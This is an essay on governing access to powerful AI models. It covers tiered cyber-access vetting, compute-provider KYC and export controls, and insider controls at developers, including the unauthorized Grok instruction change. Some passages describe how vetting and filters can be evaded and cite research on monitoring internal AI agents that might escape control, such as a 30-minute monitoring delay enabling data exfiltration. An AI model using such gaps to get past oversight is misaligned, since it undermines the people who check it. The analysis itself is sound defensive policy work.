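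These requirements would stop a casual impostor, but a patient front company could probably meet them by hiring two certified testers and doing some real work until its registration is old enough. Credit for finding a flaw may also become weaker evidence, since AI now helps less skilled people find flaws.

Specialized Access requires proof that the organization is allowed to test critical systems and a list of the tasks it can't do with Red Team Access. The US government takes part in reviewing requests for this access.

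Defense Access currently requires an approved organization to use multifactor login and replace its API keys (secret strings that programs send with each request to identify the account) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, it will also require phishing-resistant login and will no longer allow long-lived API keys. The higher tiers already require phishing-resistant login, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks on staff.

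Short-lived keys limit how long a thief can use a stolen one. The contractors who got a key for Mythos Preview had access for about two weeks. A seven-day limit on keys might have halved that, unless they could have used the same flaw to get another key.

For much of this, Anthropic relies on organizations to attest that they have the required controls. Background checks can also miss impostors. North Korean workers have used stolen or borrowed American identities to get remote jobs at hundreds of US companies, and a security firm could unknowingly hire one too.

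Everyone with access counts toward the caps of 75 and 25, including every administrator of the organization's account. If an organization on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its cap, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. An organization can add people without applying again, but anyone added in the two higher tiers must belong to the team named in the application.

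Approval normally covers only internal use, meaning work on the organization's own systems and independent research. Anthropic requires a separate approval for each service that a firm offers to clients. In a managed service, the firm's staff use Claude and the client gets only a finished report. In a constrained product, clients use software built on Claude but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let clients type requests directly to the model.

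### What the tier test measures

Anthropic tested its tiers with Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out multi-stage attacks. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), the model had 50 attempts per tier, five at each of ten challenges.

Without approval, the filters blocked every attempt at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 of 50 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 (68%), compared with a success rate of 67.6% without any safeguards.

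This is good evidence that the filters distinguish between the tiers, but it is less reassuring about what a malicious user could do with Defense Access. If each new attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. But the four successes might all have come from one easy challenge, in which case retrying the others would be much less useful. Repeated blocks would also give Anthropic a reason to look at the account, though an attacker might learn something useful before being blocked late in an attempt.

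The test measured the filters but not the vetting, because Anthropic chose the access level for each attempt and nobody had to deceive a reviewer. OpenAI's completion rates have the same limitation. Testing the vetting would require submitting fake applications, as Findley and colleagues did with company-formation firms, and counting how many the reviewers approved. The result would matter most for Red Team Access, where the filters stopped nothing and the vetting was the main barrier before the model started work.

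### How many malicious users get through

Good vetting can still leave a problem. Suppose that 10,000 people apply and 1% of them are malicious, and that reviewers stop 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly reject 5% of the honest ones.

If 100 of 10,000 applicants are malicious, and vetting approves 10 of them along with 9,405 of the 9,900 honest applicants, about one approved user in 940 is malicious. The approved users are a much safer group than the applicants, but if each of the ten malicious users can attack a hospital, the remaining risk is still serious.

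Stricter vetting would reduce the number of malicious users but would also shut out some defenders. If 100 of 10,000 applicants were malicious, and reviewers stopped 99% of them but rejected 20% of the honest applicants, one malicious user would get in and 1,980 honest people would be left out. Some of those people might have fixed serious flaws.

These figures are assumptions, and there is little data to replace them with. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 banned accounts, but describes them as only a subset of the bans. The accounts also don't show how many attackers would apply for a scheme that asks for their passport. The calculation leaves out the possibility that this request would deter many criminals from applying.

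It also assumes that each person applies once. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, which is fair to a defender who forgot a certificate. If a malicious applicant had an independent 10% chance of approval each time, they would have a 52% chance of getting in within seven attempts. A reviewer who remembers the earlier applications can prevent this, but may not recognize the same person applying through a new front company.

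Banks partly deal with this problem by reporting to a common authority, which can connect suspicious customers across banks. The published rules of the two AI schemes don't describe a similar arrangement. Unless the companies share such information privately, a firm that OpenAI rejects can apply to Anthropic without Anthropic's reviewers being warned.

Risk remains even if every approved organization is honest. Suppose one organization fills all 75 seats of Red Team Access and each user has a 0.1% chance of misusing the model in a given year. The probability that at least one user misuses it that year is 1 − 0.999<sup>75</sup>, or about 7%. With the 25 seats of Specialized Access, the probability is about 2.5%.

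A cap therefore reduces the risk from each organization, but the total risk depends on how many organizations Anthropic approves. Under the same assumption, a hundred organizations with 75 users each would average 7.5 cases of misuse a year. The cases may also not be independent, since a manager who orders an illegal attack could involve a whole team.

### Wide access or a small consortium

OpenAI argues for giving verified access to as many legitimate defenders as possible. In its view, risk depends on both the user and the model, so a developer with better evidence about users can relax the model's restrictions. The Axios article *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this approach with Anthropic's more restrictive one. OpenAI also objects on principle to a central authority choosing "who gets to defend themselves", and wants clear, objective criteria that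 it can increasingly apply automatically.

In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic justifies limiting Project Glasswing to a small group by saying that it gave the organizations behind the world's most critical software a chance to fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. ETV Bharat reports from Anthropic's survey that these partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, but fewer than half of the responding organizations said how many they had patched.

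The two arguments apply to different kinds of flaw. If a partner such as Microsoft or Apple fixes its own software, every user who installs the update benefits, so a few partners can protect a very large number of people. But Microsoft is unlikely to look for an old server that a hospital has left open to the internet. Defending the hospital requires someone who knows its network and has access to a good enough tool.

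Wide access is also more attractive if attackers already have equally capable models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders get frequent refusals from the leading models. Some researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. This complaint is strongest for work that open models already do well.

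Anthropic has also tried to offer the benefits of a model without giving direct access to it. Its Claude Security product runs Mythos on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but the customer can't ask Mythos to write an attack. This removes much of the opportunity for misuse, though a list of flaws is still useful to somebody who has uploaded stolen code.

The companies' positions have moved closer together. Anthropic now lets individual researchers apply for access to Mythos, and OpenAI gives GPT‑6 Cyber only to selected organizations. They still differ over how quickly to widen access, but both decide for themselves who gets it.

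Identity checks make Anthropic and OpenAI gatekeepers for the security profession, which increasingly depends on their tools. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI says its support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. OpenAI's criteria are supposed to be objective, but one of them, how much an applicant could strengthen the wider security field, leaves a lot of room for judgement.

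Both companies also sell security products, so they may be vetting their competitors. Restricting dangerous models requires some gatekeeping, but identity checks don't require the developer to have the final say. Rejected applicants would be better protected if an independent body could review the decision.

### Approved attackers and the four test orders

The employee in order (a) has passed the identity check as part of an approved firm. Anthropic's filters will probably stop a full attack on the opposition party if the firm has only Defense Access, but probably not if it has Red Team Access. Anthropic bans election interference in every tier, but the employee can request a search for flaws in a mail server without mentioning an election.

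The check is better at attribution, because personal logins and hardware keys make it hard for the employee to blame a colleague or a thief. The developer could also prevent many such attacks by asking the target to confirm that it wants the test. Companies that issue security certificates for websites already check that an applicant controls a site by asking the applicant to place a code on it. The employee could not place a code on the target's server without breaking in first.

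Identity checks on customers don't protect against the engineer in order (b), who reaches the model through the developer's own systems and doesn't need to be a customer.

The chief executive in order (c) can also avoid the customer scheme or use it as cover. The chief executive could tell staff to approve a front company run by a friend, and the company's requests would then look like authorized security work. A reviewer might object, but the chief executive can change the criteria or replace the reviewer.

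A government, as in order (d), can pass an identity check without lying about who it is. Anthropic accepts applications from government red teams, which name their leader and confirm that somebody with authority over the systems has approved each test. Officials who want to attack the opposition could lie about that approval, and the developer would know who they were but not what they intended. They could also apply through a front company, which is easier for a state than for a criminal because the state issues the passports and company registrations that reviewers rely on.

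## Identity checks on buyers of computing power

A developer can vet people only if they need its service. Someone who has trained their own model, downloaded an open one or stolen the weights of a closed one doesn't need an account with a developer, but does need chips to run the model. Many organizations rent chips from cloud companies, also called compute providers, such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure. Some researchers therefore want compute providers to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks as well.

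Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that rented chips are easier to control than sold ones. A compute provider can cut a customer off at any time, while a seller cannot take back a chip or decide how the buyer uses it. The provider also already measures how much computation each customer uses, for billing.

### Egan and Heim's scheme

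Egan and Heim's scheme would apply only to customers who use a very large amount of computation, measured in total operations. They suggest starting at the amount that developers used to train leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, a level that only a handful of models had reached. The US government would review the threshold regularly with industry, partly because better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computation.

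A customer above the threshold would give the provider its registration papers and a list of its directors. It would also give the date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number of its key staff and beneficial owners. It would explain in general terms how it planned to use the chips, and the provider might ask about anyone the customer sublet them to. The provider would check these answers against government registries, watch for use that did not fit the stated purpose, and record what it supplied or refused.

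The provider would report a customer to the government only if the customer matched a government-defined "high-risk" profile. Egan and Heim's examples include unclear funding, owners with strong ties to a country of concern, and a request for far more computation than today's leading models need. The government could order a provider to pause or stop service to a customer that broke the rules.

It could also fine providers, carry out spot checks and reward whistleblowers. Banking history suggests that fines improve compliance. Regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the US Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

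### What a provider can infer without reading customer data

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers protect models from theft, record who used how much computation, verify what customers claim about their work, and restrict customers who break the rules.

A provider can do much of this from information it already has. It knows which chips a customer rented and for how long, so it can estimate how many operations the customer performed. It also knows how the customer asked for the chips to be connected. Training a large model usually takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, while a finished model can answer users from many small groups of chips that work separately. Heim and colleagues conclude that providers could probably learn to recognize large training runs, though the methods still need to be made robust against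 customers who disguise their work.

The provider cannot see what data a customer trains on or whether the customer has tested the model for safety. It also cannot tell whether somebody is using a finished model to look for flaws in a hospital's software or in an opposition party's. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at the customer's data.

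Many leading AI companies own their data centres or partner closely with the companies that own them. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply when a company uses its own chips, but that company would then be reporting on its own management.

### From a proposed rule to an export control

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign customers. According to the law firm Blank Rome, cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have to identify foreign customers, and Commerce could restrict or ban particular foreigners, or customers from particular places. The companies would also have to report any foreigner they knew to be training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, a company could not avoid this duty by choosing not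 to find out.

The proposal covered more than AI chips. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* notes that the proposal defined cloud services to include domain name services, and that the government would have to approve each company's identification procedures in advance.

The proposal responded to two executive orders. President Trump's Executive Order 13984 of January 2021 called for the identity checks, and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added the reports on AI training, with a provisional threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but left the 2021 order in place, so Commerce could still have finalized the identity-check requirement. But the rule was still a proposal in March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in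 a database of AI policy documents. No final version appears to have followed.

Export controls have since taken over part of this role. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced chips to China. But the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology. Chinese companies that could not buy the chips therefore rented them in data centres in South-East Asia, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

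The first new requirement came in January 2026, when BIS agreed to consider individual applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), the exporter must describe the buyer's KYC procedures to BIS and list any intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

A much broader rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that the usual restrictions don't cover if the supplier knows the centre will rent a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote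 Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that this equals about 750 H100s.

The rule also requires a foreign data centre to get a licence for chips it already has if it later starts to serve such customers above the limit. Suppliers must keep records of the data centre's customer checks, including who owns its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre won't provide this information, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping.

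BIS may not have the power to do all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. The House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. BIS now maintains that the rentals have been illegal since 2023.

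The November rule is narrower than Egan and Heim's scheme in that it depends mainly on where a customer or its parent company is based. It does not require a provider in Virginia to identify an American who rents chips there. The rule also exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online retailers and social media companies.

### A training run and a single server

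An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. It reaches the 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> mentioned earlier only at lower precision. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so we assume each performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second.

A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations then takes 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds. To finish in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), a customer needs about 29,000 chips. Renting them for that time costs about $139 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. A provider will notice an order of this size. Egan and Heim point out that even orders in the tens of millions of dollars usually involve negotiations with sales staff, and that customers have to reserve scarce chips in advance.

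Running a trained model takes far less computing power than training one. A server with eight H200s has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each. The largest models may need several servers.

| Customer | Chips | Useful operations in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a model at the 2023 order's threshold | 29,000 | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Stays just under the November 2026 limit | 750 | 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
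| Runs a finished model on one server | 8 | 2.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

At this rate, the single server would need almost a thousand years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A thief with stolen model weights could rent it and would look to the provider like any small business.

Lowering the threshold would not solve this. To catch someone who rents eight chips for one day, the government would have to set it more than 350,000 times lower, and it would then cover university laboratories and many start-ups. Egan and Heim decided against covering all AI models because doing so would burden industry and produce too much information to be useful. They explicitly leave the computation needed to run finished models for later work, which limits what their scheme can do about abuse of an existing tool.

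One suggested compromise is for providers to carry out a light identity check on every customer and a thorough one above the threshold. A light check would not stop a thief, but it might help the police identify one. The 2024 proposal would have partly achieved this, since its identity checks applied to foreign customers of any size, but it would not have covered an American thief.

### Ways around the check

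A developer could avoid detection by splitting a training run among several providers, much as some bank customers began splitting large sums into smaller ones when US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. If a developer rents 2,900 chips from each of ten providers, each provider sees only a tenth of a 10<sup>26</sup> training run, well below the 50% at which Egan and Heim propose the first warning.

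Egan and Heim reply that providers could compare customer lists. US competition law may restrict this, but regulators have accepted the sharing of information about cyber threats. A cryptographic technique called private set intersection can also show which customers two companies share without revealing the others. Training a model across ten sites is also awkward, because the chips need fast connections to one another. Running the finished model on a hundred servers doesn't pose this problem, because the copies don't need to communicate.

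The November rule partly addresses splitting by counting the chips in linked data centres together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites networked to share resources and balance workloads. A Chinese company that rented 700 chips at each of five unconnected sites, 3,500 in total, would therefore seem to stay below the limit.

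The customer can also use an intermediary. Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, a Polish article, relays a Wall Street Journal finding that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, gained access to about 2,300 restricted Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia. The Indonesian operator reportedly bought them only after it had found its Chinese customer. An identity check alone would have changed nothing, because the operator knew who the customer was and there was no clear rule against the deal. The November rule covers direct and indirect access, and 2,300 chips would be about three times over its limit even if they were no faster than H100s.

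Identity checks are harder when the buyer is an intermediary that hides the real customer. Egan and Heim propose that providers ask buyers for their beneficial owners. They hoped that a new US requirement that companies report these owners to the Treasury would help, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. They also suggested that officials themselves investigate the few very large customers, which still makes sense for big training runs but is unworkable for single servers.

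Finally, a customer can avoid providers by owning the chips. Export licences are one response, but they don't cover buyers inside the United States, and smugglers can evade them. A senator's office cited reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals above $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. US and Singaporean authorities have also investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes a criminal investigation that is still under way, so the suspicion is unproven.

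Egan and Heim raise the possibility of extending KYC to companies that sell chips or use their own. Congress is considering a different remedy, the Chip Security Act, which would help the government track where chips go. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which had not passed as of early December 2026. Tracking could show that a server had left for China, but not what someone in Washington was doing with one. Controlling how chips are used would require locks built into them.

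### The four test orders and the list of AI users

The employee in order (a) uses the developer's service and does not rent chips, so an identity check by the compute provider does not affect the attack on the opposition party.

These checks are meant to catch people like the engineer in order (b), at least if the engineer copies the weights and runs them elsewhere. But one rented server is far below any threshold anyone has proposed for a thorough check. The provider's billing records might help identify the engineer afterwards, unless the engineer paid through somebody else. If the engineer runs the model on the developer's own servers, there are no such billing records.

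The chief executive in order (c) already has chips and can assign some of them to the search. If the developer rents them, the provider sees only a little more or less activity from a huge customer. The check would be more useful against a larger abuse, such as secretly training a new model loyal to the chief executive. An independent provider could have a record of a training run that the company never declared, but if the company owns the data centre, the record is held by the people it might incriminate.

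An attacking government, as in order (d), may have its own chips and can exempt itself from the rules it writes, so identity checks on compute buyers would not stop its attack. The checks would also give it a list of who can build or run advanced AI, which it might not otherwise have.

Parts of such a list already exist. BIS receives the names of remote users with applications for licences to export H200 chips to China. Since November, exporters who send advanced chips without a licence to US-owned companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil have had to report the end users every month. Egan and Heim's scheme would add domestic developers, and providers would keep the home addresses of those developers' owners on file. The government could use such information to find a secret weapons project, or to find a company that works for the opposition and put pressure on its owners.

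It could also change the definition of "high-risk", or order a provider to cut off a security firm defending the opposition's computers. Political discretion already affects enforcement. The Korea Times reports that Trump suggested his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions related to Megaspeed to protect relations with China. According to a BIS statement (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed BIS to issue it.

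A high threshold limits this danger because it keeps the list short and leaves ordinary users off it. The light check on everyone would do the most to identify a thief with a single server, but it would also create a much longer list. That list would be less dangerous if providers kept it and the government needed a court order to see each entry. The government would then have to name a suspect before it learned what that person had rented.

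## Controls on the developer's own staff and leaders

Checks on customers and chip buyers do not cover the people who run the service. An engineer at the developer may be able to use an unrestricted model without applying for access, create an account that skips the identity check, loosen a misuse filter or rewrite a model's standing instructions. A manager may be able to grant a customer an exemption with one email.

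The developer can't lock out its own staff and leaders, because somebody has to run unrestricted models to find out how dangerous they are, and somebody has to repair the filters when they block honest users. The staff who maintain the controls also know where the gaps are. Fewer people can refuse a request from someone more senior, and Davidson and colleagues worry most about senior executives.

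### Permissions that fit the job

Developers can apply least privilege through role-based permissions and time limits. A role-based permission is tied to a job, so someone who moves from the evaluation team to sales can no longer run the unrestricted model. With time limits, even a member of the evaluation team has to request access for a set period, such as four hours, and give a reason. The access then expires automatically.

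If staff must request temporary access and give a reason, a stolen login is useless most of the time, and each request leaves a record of what the person claimed to be doing. But time limits slow down an engineer who has to repair a server urgently. A company will probably want an emergency route for such cases, and has to monitor its use closely.

Permissions accumulate if nobody removes the old ones, and a spying case at Twitter shows the harm this can do. Ahmad Abouammo worked there from 2013 to 2015, managing relations with prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa. His job gave him access to a tool that could retrieve users' private data (Collins, 2026). In December 2014, a Saudi official gave him a watch that he later advertised as worth $42,000, and he began looking up critics of the Saudi royal family. He also received two payments of $100,000, according to trial evidence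 summarized in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*.

Abouammo could look up only a few scattered records. In February 2015, according to BuzzFeed News, he put the Saudis in touch with Ali Alzabarah, an engineer who helped keep the site running and had much wider access. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* (2019) sets out charges that both men used their employee logins to collect dissidents' email addresses, phone numbers and other details for the Saudi government.

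From May 2015, Alzabarah allegedly looked up more than 6,000 Twitter users, including at least 33 whose data Saudi police had asked Twitter to disclose in emergency requests. Twitter had agreed in at least five instances, so an insider would have given the Saudis a way to get the rest of the data.

A Twitter security engineer told the FBI that Alzabarah may have had "grandfathered access" to the look-up tool, meaning a permission left over from earlier, but his job gave him no reason to open user accounts (SecureWorld, 2019). Twitter lacked a regular review of permissions, which would have removed his access. A simple alarm would also have helped, since he made 6,000 look-ups in about six months, or more than 30 a day, when his work required none.

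A review of permissions would not have stopped Abouammo, because his role did include the tool. In his case, Twitter seems to have lacked a check that tied each look-up to a reason, such as a user's request for help. A former colleague also told BuzzFeed News that nobody had warned the team that outsiders might approach them for user data.

Twitter confronted Alzabarah on 2 December 2015 and took his laptop. He flew to Saudi Arabia the next day and has not stood trial, so the claims about him remain allegations. A jury convicted Abouammo in August 2022, and a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison that December. He left prison in June 2025. On 11 June 2026, the US Supreme Court overturned his conviction for falsifying a document because prosecutors had tried him for it in the wrong state. Raymond (2026), in *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee’s obstruction conviction in Saudi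 spy case*, reports that the ruling did not affect his convictions for fraud and for acting as an unregistered foreign agent.

### Reviewing changes to instructions and filters

An insider can also misuse a model by changing how it behaves for everyone. The usual safeguard is change review, a form of separation of duties in which a colleague of the author must approve a new filter or new standing instructions before the live system accepts them.

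On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the instructions of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok then began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted, xAI said that the change was unauthorized and that someone had circumvented its review process. This is xAI's own account, and the company did not say who made the change or how it got past review.

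xAI reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It promised to publish Grok's instructions, to add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The missing control was enforcement. xAI had a rule that someone must review each change, but its live system evidently accepted one that nobody had reviewed. The gap may not have been new either. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recalls that in February 2025 an xAI co-founder had blamed an employee for another unapproved change.

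Publishing the instructions helps outsiders notice a change, but they have to trust that the published text is the one the model receives. Review also doesn't prevent a bad change that the company itself wants. In July 2025, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" after a further change to its instructions, and xAI removed the new directive (NPR, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). xAI did not blame a rogue employee for adding it.

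Review works better when the reviewer has no stake in the change. Davidson and colleagues recommend dividing development among separate teams and having several people review all the code that goes into a model. They want different human teams to control different stages even after AI does most of the work. They also suggest computing a digital fingerprint of the weights immediately after training and storing copies in several safe places, so that later changes to the weights can be detected by computing the fingerprint again and comparing it with the stored copies. This check can't detect tampering with the training itself.

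Separate teams are independent of each other only below the first manager they share. For example, if a product manager wants to exempt a customer from a filter, a safeguards team that reports to a different vice-president can refuse. But if the product manager's vice-president and the safeguards team's vice-president both report to the chief executive, the chief executive can overrule the refusal.

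Reviewing changes one at a time can also miss a gradual loosening of the rules. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) points out that code reviewers assess individual changes rather than their combined effect. Twenty exemptions to a filter can each look reasonable but together leave it blocking very little.

### Monitoring internal use and vetting staff

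Davidson and colleagues suggest that a developer's staff should have access to unrestricted models only through an interface that logs and monitors their requests, or only with permission from several people. They add that a developer could avoid training unrestricted models, though this would make it harder to find out what its models can do without safeguards.

The reviewers need to know each person's job. Searching for flaws in a mail server is routine for a security tester but odd for someone who works on speech recognition. Davidson and colleagues consider two ways to handle work that could be either research or abuse. The developer could allow and log it, then later compare it with the person's official duties, or the model could refuse until several people have signed off. Later review takes less time, but by then someone may already have stolen the opposition party's mail. Davidson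 and colleagues would require more signatures for projects that use a lot of computing power, because those could produce more dangerous models.

Carlucci and colleagues tried to work out from public documents how a typical frontier developer controls its internal AI agents. Their main concern is AI systems that escape human control, but the same monitoring would have to catch a human insider who uses an agent. They infer that the controls include extensive logs, automated flags and human auditors who read a minority of cases in depth. One weakness they raise is a 30-minute delay in monitoring. An agent that copies ten megabytes a second could take 18 gigabytes of mail in that time.

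Outsiders cannot tell from a list of controls whether the controls work. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that a designated team try to get unauthorized access to unrestricted models, and to build hidden loyalties into new ones, under conditions as realistic as possible. This would be more informative than an audit of written procedures, because a written procedure can be bypassed, as xAI's was.

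Background checks are meant to keep untrustworthy people away from sensitive systems. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US government does this for staff with classified access. The government judges them all by common guidelines, keeps vetting them after they start work, monitors activity on classified networks and approaches anyone who seems to be heading towards a harmful act.

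These checks are much stricter than a typical company's, and spies have still passed them. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official, sold counterintelligence secrets to Moscow over some two decades. A check when Twitter hired Abouammo in 2013 would have found no bribes, because he received the watch a year later. Continuous checks of his finances might also have missed the first $100,000, which went to an account in Lebanon in his father's name. Vetting is probably weakest against a chief executive, who may be driven only by ambition and have no debts, criminal record or foreign paymaster.

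### Employees who raise the alarm

When technical controls fail, a colleague who notices something wrong may be the last means of detection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) gives some of these colleagues legal protection. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, 2025).

The act protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). The company's officers and directors regularly receive these reports, but an officer accused in a report does not receive that one, even if the officer is the chief executive.

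The break-in at the opposition party may not qualify as a catastrophic risk under the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. An employee who reported the break-in would have a better case under California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of suspected crimes.

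The special protections also cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. Lawmakers removed contractors from these protections, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. This is a large gap, given that about 50,000 people at outside vendors had access to Anthropic's models with the biological-weapons filters off. Luskin (2025) argues that the act falls short in protecting whistleblowers, but credits it with protecting internal reports and requiring employers to post employees' rights in the workplace.

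New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended, probably has no whistleblower protections. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) states that the final law has none, though it keeps a duty to report incidents within 72 hours. None of the section headings in the amended act mentions whistleblowers (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). National Law Review describes a ban on retaliation against employees who report serious risks, but it describes the text before the amendment. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

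Davidson and colleagues also want AI systems to alert independent outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. These alerts could partly make up for the loss of human coworkers who used to notice such requests, provided nobody can switch the alerts off.

### What developers and the law promise

SB 53 covers what a developer does with its own models. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so a developer can't avoid the law by never selling access. Large developers must regularly send a state agency summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). These summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests (California Legislature), so journalists and customers won't see them.

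Developers can sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to run background checks on staff and contractors who could access unreleased model weights, and to train employees to recognize and report insider threats. The code is more specific about insiders than California's law, though background checks are among the weaker defences against a chief executive.

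The table compares the main recommendations of Davidson and colleagues with the public record. Most of the record consists of claims that outsiders haven't verified.

| Recommendation | Public record, 2025–2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor internal use of unrestricted models, or require several approvals | Anthropic lists approval by two people for access to weights; it also found the vendor setting that had switched off its filters | Self-reported |
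| Have several people review all development code | Developers describe human review of code that AI agents write | Self-reported |
| Make security hold against senior executives | Anthropic recommends this to the industry but does not commit to it | Self-reported |
| Share how the company uses its models | California requires risk summaries, which stay confidential | Law |
| Protect whistleblowers | California protects some employees but no contractors; New York's AI law apparently has no protections | Law |

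Developers' public documents describe in fair detail how rules are enforced, but give much less information about who writes them. Carlucci and colleagues found that the documents describe access controls, restricted environments for AI agents and automated security tests, but don't identify who sets the policy behind each one. They also found that the documents name an authority that can expand the use of a model inside the company, but none that can restrict it. Developers may well have such people without naming them. Still, an outsider can't tell whether the chief executive could rewrite the access policy alone, which is the main question about order (c).

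### When the chief executive removes the controls

All these controls depend on people whom a chief executive can dismiss, including the reviewer who refuses an exemption and the security chief who hired that reviewer. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards, but they argue that no single leader can remove some of them, and that the others are harder to remove when they are efficient and have a convincing justification.

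Contracts can prevent the chief executive from changing some of the rules alone. Davidson and colleagues suggest contracts that let both the developer and a government customer veto especially dangerous projects. A large customer could also insist on notice before the developer changes its access policy. These terms would make it harder to change the policy openly, but a customer can't enforce a term if it never learns of the breach, and one secret search might leave no evidence that the customer could see. A government that wants the search done would also have no reason to enforce the contract.

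The law has more force, because a chief executive can't repeal it. But SB 53's maximum civil penalty is $1 million, under 1% of the roughly $139 million it would cost to rent the chips for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Hacking is also a crime, and executives fear prison more than a fine on the company, though they fear it much less if they expect to control the prosecutors.

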